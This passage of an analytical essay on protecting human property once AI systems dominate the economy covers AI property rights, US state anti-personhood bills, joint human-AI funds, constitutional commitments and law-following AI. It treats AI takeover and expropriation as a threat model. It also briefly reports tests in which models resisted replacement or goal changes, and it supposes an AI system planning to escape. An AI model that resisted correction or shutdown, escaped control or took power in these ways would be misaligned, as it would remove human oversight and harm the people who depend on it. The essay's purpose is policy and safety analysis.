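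People could make unprovoked use of the switches less likely by giving themselves something to lose. Williamson notes that trading partners can reassure each other if both have specialised assets at risk. For example, people could put part of their wealth into a fund that AI systems would receive if anyone used the switches without a prior breach. Somebody would have to decide whether a breach had occurred, and both humans and AI systems would need a reason to accept the decision.

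## Tying human rights to AI rights by design

Switches and bonds work by threatening AI systems, which gives those systems a reason to disarm people first. A gentler approach is to design property rules so that AI systems can't remove human owners without putting their own property at risk. People would have to do this while they still write the laws.

The comparison with pensioners shows how much a design would have to achieve. In that example, human claims cost each AI system 2 percent of its income a year, and the systems could jointly abolish the claims if each made a single payment of 0.5 percent of a year's income. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a system that earned 100 a year would gain 2 × 0.95/0.05 − 0.5 = 37.5 from abolishing the claims.

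This ignores the chance that a group that rewrites the rules once will do it again. Suppose the 100 a year is a 5 percent return on wealth of 2,000. An AI system would refuse to help abolish human claims if doing so raised its own chance of losing everything by more than 37.5/2,000, or about 1.9 percentage points. If human claims cost it 20 a year, the threshold would be about 19 points. A design succeeds if it keeps this added risk above the threshold even when AI systems negotiate the change together.

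### Property rights for AI systems

Assadi's proposal would let AI systems hold land, shares and bank accounts under the same law as people. The same registry would list a teacher's house and an AI system's data centre, and the same courts would hear disputes about both. An AI that helped cancel people's property titles would weaken the records that prove its own.

If AIs owned property, courts could also punish them by taking it. Salib and Goldstein point out that without property, legal penalties do little to deter an AI that already expects its company to switch it off.

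Assadi adds a commercial argument in *The case for AI property rights*. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only from systems that wanted to repay it, so companies would have more reason to learn how to train such systems. This is plausible, but an AI could repay its developer and still steal from everyone else.

Rights granted after humans became obsolete would achieve little, because AI systems that could take everything wouldn't need permission to own it. Assadi accepts that his proposal depends on how fast AI systems overtake people. If this takes decades, AI systems will build up savings under human law while they still need human cooperation. He thinks they will be "stuck with" that law once human labour is obsolete. If it takes months, they may never have depended on human courts.

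"Stuck with" may be too strong even for the slow case. Sweden's parliament voted in 1963 to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, and the whole country switched one morning in September 1967. AI systems that could plan together as well as the Swedish government did could presumably change a rule about who may own things.

#### Giving AI systems power early

The proposal could also speed up the loss of human control. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows 5 percent. They would own half of everything in less than 22 years, and they could spend some of that wealth on lobbying. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI systems would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They want natural persons to keep control of AI systems.

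Assadi thinks that refusing AI systems any rights is dangerous too, because it would make "AIs against humans" the obvious way to divide the world. He mentions Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804 after a successful slave revolt. But it isn't clear that AI systems would respond to being owned the way enslaved people did. Whether to grant them rights also depends on what they want. If they want things that are dangerous to people, giving them money early helps them get those things. If they don't, people have less need of the protection.

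It is also hard in practice to decide what counts as one owner. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* notes that it is unclear whether a copied neural network is one AI or several. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, quotes an abstract in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. Their owners could therefore split a business into many entities with little capital each. A court that fined one of them would recover very little, which weakens the argument that property gives AI systems something to lose.

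Zucca also points out that many entities might run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm across all of them at once. Similarly, a thousand AI owners that reasoned identically might all conclude on the same day that they could safely abolish human property, and each could predict that the others had concluded the same.

#### One registry, two kinds of owner

A shared legal system can still treat some owners differently from others. In 1913, California barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from buying farmland. The wording targeted Japanese immigrants, whom federal law did not allow to become citizens. They used the same courts and land registries as everyone else, and these enforced the ban until the state's supreme court struck it down in 1952. White farmers kept buying and mortgaging land with little fear that the state would bar them too.

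This is a serious problem for Assadi's design. AI systems could draw a similarly clear line, and a shared registry would raise their own risk only if they doubted that the line would hold. They might doubt it if they varied widely in ability and age, as in the argument about obsolescence.

#### Where the law stands

Several American states already draw that line in law. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*, "person" in the Tennessee Code no longer includes artificial intelligence, software or any type of machine.

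Other states have considered such laws but have not enacted them. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. A Missouri bill would stop AI systems from owning property or managing a company, and a Senate committee heard testimony on it in March, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

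Ohio's version, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient. It would also bar them from owning property or managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House committee that handles AI. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that in November 2026 he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote.

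The sponsors mostly want to stop people from blaming their software. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the same worry. The concern is reasonable for today's systems, but Rost points out that none of these laws and bills includes a sunset clause, which would make legislators vote again after some years. If Assadi is right that AI systems need to accumulate property while they still depend on people, a permanent ban could outlast the only period when his design would work. Such a ban also writes the distinction between humans and machines into the definition of a person, where a later legislature of AI systems could reverse it.

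Delaware may instead create a legal entity for AI agents. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI agent would manage day to day and that could own property and be sued in its own name. A committee would admit each company to a supervised trial, and the programme would end after 30 months. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one of the two proposers would run the scheme and the other founded the firm building it. Jenkins (2026), a sceptic, expects legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

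Under the draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would own nothing. Each company would have a single member, a person or another entity, that kept the profits. Applicants would also have to swear that they can terminate the agent. The bill's trial would show how courts deal with AI managers, but it wouldn't give an AI system savings to protect.

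### Funds that humans and AI systems own together

Human property would be harder to single out if humans and AI systems owned the same assets. A retired teacher and an AI system might both hold units in a fund that owned farms, power stations and chip factories. Anyone who taxed the fund would hurt its AI holders as well as the teacher. To hurt only the teacher, they would have to find out which units were hers.

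Nobody seems to have proposed joint funds for this purpose. The idea is an inference from Hanson's advice to mix humans and robots in the same alliances, and from existing proposals for sovereign wealth funds, whose beneficiaries would all be human.

Pooling also reduces the gain from self-dealing like the cement family's. Suppose AI systems own 90 percent of a fund and all of a private company, and they move assets worth 100 from the fund to the company. They lose 90 as holders of the fund and gain 100 as owners of the company. If the move costs 9 in fees and waste, they are only 1 better off. If humans had owned 40 percent of the fund, the same move would have gained the AI systems 31. So people would be safest holding small stakes in many funds that AI systems mostly own, and least safe in a fund that only people own.

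The AI system that manages the fund might own only 1 percent of it, in which case it would gain 90 by moving the same assets to a company of its own. But 89 of the 100 would come from other AI systems, which would object to protect their own stakes. Human holders would benefit from that objection without having to offer those systems anything.

#### Sorting the owners

A controller could avoid hurting AI holders by taking only the units that humans hold. The fund has to know where to send each dividend, so someone has a list of accounts. Numbered accounts would hide the owners' names, but an account that pays for groceries and dentistry almost certainly belongs to a human.

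The controller wouldn't have to sort human holdings from AI holdings very accurately. Suppose a fund is worth 1,000, of which humans own 100 and AI systems own the rest. If the controller misclassifies 1 percent of the holdings on each side, it takes 99 from humans and mistakenly takes 9 from AI systems. The error rate would have to reach 10 percent before AI holders lost as much as humans did. A misclassified AI could also prove what it was and get its money back.

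California's land laws show that legislators can discriminate among shareholders as well as landowners. Some Japanese immigrants held farmland through companies, so in 1920 the state extended its ban on their owning farmland to shares in companies that owned it. The US Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1923, in a case where a shareholder wanted to sell 28 shares in a farm company to a Japanese man. The company and its other shareholders kept their land.

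A more recent case is a little more encouraging. In 2022 the European Union froze the reserves of Russia's central bank. About €190 billion of them were held at Euroclear, a Belgian company that also holds securities for banks and investors around the world. Euroclear could easily separate the Russian assets, and its other clients kept trading. But European governments hesitated for years to confiscate the money outright, partly because the European Central Bank warned that other countries might move their reserves out of the euro. Those countries could imagine their own reserves being confiscated one day. A joint fund would protect human owners in the same way only if AI holders could imagine losing their own assets like this.

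#### Leaving the fund

AI systems that feared such trouble could avoid joint funds from the start. If they expected someone to freeze human assets one day, they would pay slightly less for units in a mixed fund than for units in one that only AI systems owned. As the more cautious systems left, the human share of the mixed fund would rise, which would make the fund a better target for a freeze and give the remaining systems more reason to leave. A law could require every large fund to admit both kinds of owner, but AI systems could still avoid the funds by owning companies directly.

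AI holders who acted together wouldn't need to sort anyone. With 90 percent of the votes, they could sell all the fund's assets for a tenth of their value to a new fund that admitted only AI systems. Each AI holder would receive new units to make up for its loss, while the humans would share whatever the old fund was paid. This is a freeze-out like those in Bulgaria. A rule requiring the minority's consent would again depend on a regulator outside the company.

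### Rules that apply to every owner

A constitution could have a single clause that forbids the state to take property from humans or AI systems without full payment, and it could require a large majority to change that clause. AI systems that wanted to legally take people's property without full payment would then have to amend the clause that also protected their own.

North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) is the classic account of how such limits can work. English kings had repeatedly failed to honour their debts. In 1672, for instance, Charles II suspended payments on loans of more than £1 million. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and it soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during an expensive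 war. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s.

The people these rules protected kept the power to defend the rules. Wealthy men sat in Parliament and lent money to the government, and they had just helped remove a king. The political scientist David Stasavage later argued that lenders were more confident when the Whigs, who had closer ties to the government's creditors, were in office. If he is right, the constitution worked largely because the creditors had power within it. Humans who lived off their property under AI rule wouldn't have that power.

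#### India's privy purses

The Indian princes are a closer match. When India became independent in 1947, hundreds of princes still ruled their own states. They agreed to merge these states into India, giving up their armies and revenues. In return, the government promised each prince a yearly tax-free payment called a *privy purse*, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed.

By 1970 the payments to the princes totalled about 48 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the national budget. Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish them that year, but its amendment fell less than one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes at once, which would have ended the payments without an amendment. In December the Supreme Court struck down his order. Gandhi called an early election, won more than two-thirds of the seats in the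 lower house and had the constitution amended in December 1971.

The supermajority rule and the court therefore protected the princes for little more than a year. The small size of the payments didn't protect them either. Gandhi gained very little money by stopping the payments, but many voters disliked paying hereditary princes for doing nothing. In the model, G can be larger than the money taken if taking it is popular. AI systems might not feel anything like resentment, but human owners shouldn't assume that a claim is safe because it is tiny.

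The form of the promise also made it easy to break. It covered one named group and stood in its own article, which Parliament could delete without touching anyone else's rights. Many former princes kept their palaces and other private property, which they held under ordinary law, and some turned them into hotels. This supports the case for general rules. In the same month, though, Parliament passed another amendment that stopped courts from reviewing whether the state had paid enough for property it took, so other owners had some reason to worry about a government that was willing to do both.

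#### Changing a general rule

If a general clause protects "every owner", AI systems could amend it to say "every AI owner". How hard this would be depends partly on who votes. Suppose an amendment needs three-quarters of the votes and votes are proportional to wealth, so that humans can block it while they own more than a quarter of all wealth. If humans start with 90 percent and their wealth grows 5 percent a year while total wealth grows 30 percent, they will lose their veto after about six years. If only humans could vote, they would keep the veto for as long as the AI systems that ran the courts chose to respect it.

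The better hope is that AI systems would be afraid to reopen the question of who counts as an owner. They would have to decide whether outdated models qualified and whether a thousand copies were one owner or a thousand, and any of them might end up with less than it had. Americans have a similar fear about their constitution. It allows the states to call a convention to propose amendments, but they have never done so, and opponents warn that delegates could rewrite everything. However, Americans have amended single clauses many times without reopening the rest, and AI systems would presumably do the same.

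General rules also give people little protection against taxes that fall mainly on them, such as a heavy land tax. The constitution could exempt a modest home and garden for every owner. But AI systems could split themselves into millions of owners to claim the exemption, as Zucca expects businesses to do with liability, and the tax would then raise nothing. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the exemption to humans, which would make it a special favour to a named group, like the privy purses.

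### Promises to weaker AI systems

People could also set a precedent by keeping promises to AI systems while those systems are still weak. The systems might later apply the same rule to people, because they would expect to become obsolete themselves and want the rule to still hold then.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a small start in November 2025. It committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a model) of every model it had released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. One reason was safety, because in some tests Claude models had misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

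This promise is very cheap to keep. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which cost roughly $500 a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. An AI system deciding whether to give up a gain of 100 would learn little from a company that gave up $500. The promise also covers only storage, not use, which is like letting a person keep the deeds to a house she could never enter.

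#### Deals with AI systems

Paying an AI system would be a stronger test. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) argues that people may one day want to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, and that AI companies should start earning the necessary trust now. For example, a company might pay a system to reveal that it was planning to escape.

Suppose the system thinks it has a 5 percent chance of escaping and would value success at 1,000, so that trying is worth 50 to it. An offer worth 100 for a confession is better only if the system is more than 50 percent sure that the company will honor it. That confidence is hard to create, because companies constantly test their models with made-up scenarios, and any offer could be another test. Finnveden suggests that a company could adopt a special phrase that it uses only when telling the truth.

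Deals like this might protect human owners more directly than the precedent would. An AI system paid in shares that it would receive over the next fifty years would lose money if anyone destroyed the institutions that held them. Many early AI systems with such claims would have a reason to keep human courts and banks working. But no court would currently enforce the deal for an AI, since the law doesn't recognise it as a person. The system would have to rely on the company's promise or on a human trustee.

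A deal that benefits both sides is easier to believe than a one-sided promise not to switch a system off. But it has a weakness as a precedent, because a company that pays for a confession gets something useful in return. Obsolete humans would have nothing useful to offer AI systems, so the systems could admire the company's honesty and still see no reason to follow its example.

If AI systems were rewriting the rules together, those with claims on human institutions could ask for compensation first. If human property were worth 100 to the group and those claims were worth 10, the group could pay the claims in full and keep 90. The compensated systems would then have no further reason to defend human owners, unless they thought that a group willing to cancel human claims would also cancel theirs.

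### Training AI systems to obey the law

All of these designs try to make robbery unprofitable. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, instead propose building AI agents that obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, summarises the main requirement as refusing illegal acts even if they would serve the people the agent works for. Human agents already have this duty. An accountant who helps a client hide income, for example, can't use the client's instructions as an excuse.

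The proposal mainly concerns AI agents working for people. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the concern that governments might give AI agents official powers. An AI that ran the share register would refuse an unlawful order to delete someone's shares, as an honest human registrar should.

The great advantage for human owners is that this would be a value, not a residual motive. It wouldn't depend on human usefulness, other AI systems or fear of a successor, so it could restrain even a singleton. But people would have to instil it reliably, and nobody yet knows how to do that in a superintelligent system. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. The field is still small, though 32 researchers contributed to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

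Existing law may also be a poor guide for such systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For example, it says that large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. An AI could probably find many ways to move wealth away from people without breaking any law.

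#### Passing the value on

An AI system that wanted the law to prevail would have good reason to build successors that wanted the same. Salib and Goldstein mention tests in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. This tendency is alarming if the goals are bad, but it could also help preserve respect for the law.

The system's exact values matter, though. It might want the law to prevail everywhere, or it might only refuse to break the law itself. If it only refuses to break the law itself, it could build a successor that is willing to break the law, as long as building it was legal. People could close this gap by making it illegal to build an AI that doesn't obey the law, and the first system would then have to comply.

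Copying errors are a further problem. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of failing to pass the value on, and no later generation recovers it, the chance that it survives falls to one half after 69 generations. That would take 69 years if a new generation appeared every year, but less than six if one appeared every month. An AI might make fewer mistakes than this in designing its successors, but it would be checking a system more capable than itself. Selection could speed up the loss, because systems that ignored the law might grow more quickly than those that obeyed it. A singleton wouldn't face this competition, and it might not need to build successors.

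#### Changing the law lawfully

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the question of why AI agents should obey the law at all. It also matters to human owners which laws the agents would obey. An AI treasury official who obeyed the law perfectly would have kept paying the privy purses in 1970, when the order to stop was invalid, but would have stopped at the end of 1971, when a lawful amendment ended them.

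If AI systems came to control the legislature, law-following systems could lawfully vote to tax human owners until nothing remained. People could try to prevent this by reserving for humans the power to amend property law, and by training AI systems to treat that reservation as binding. Law-following systems would then protect human owners even against an agreement among all the AI systems in the world, because they would not recognise the agreement as law. But those systems might also persuade human voters to give the power away, and that transfer would be lawful too.
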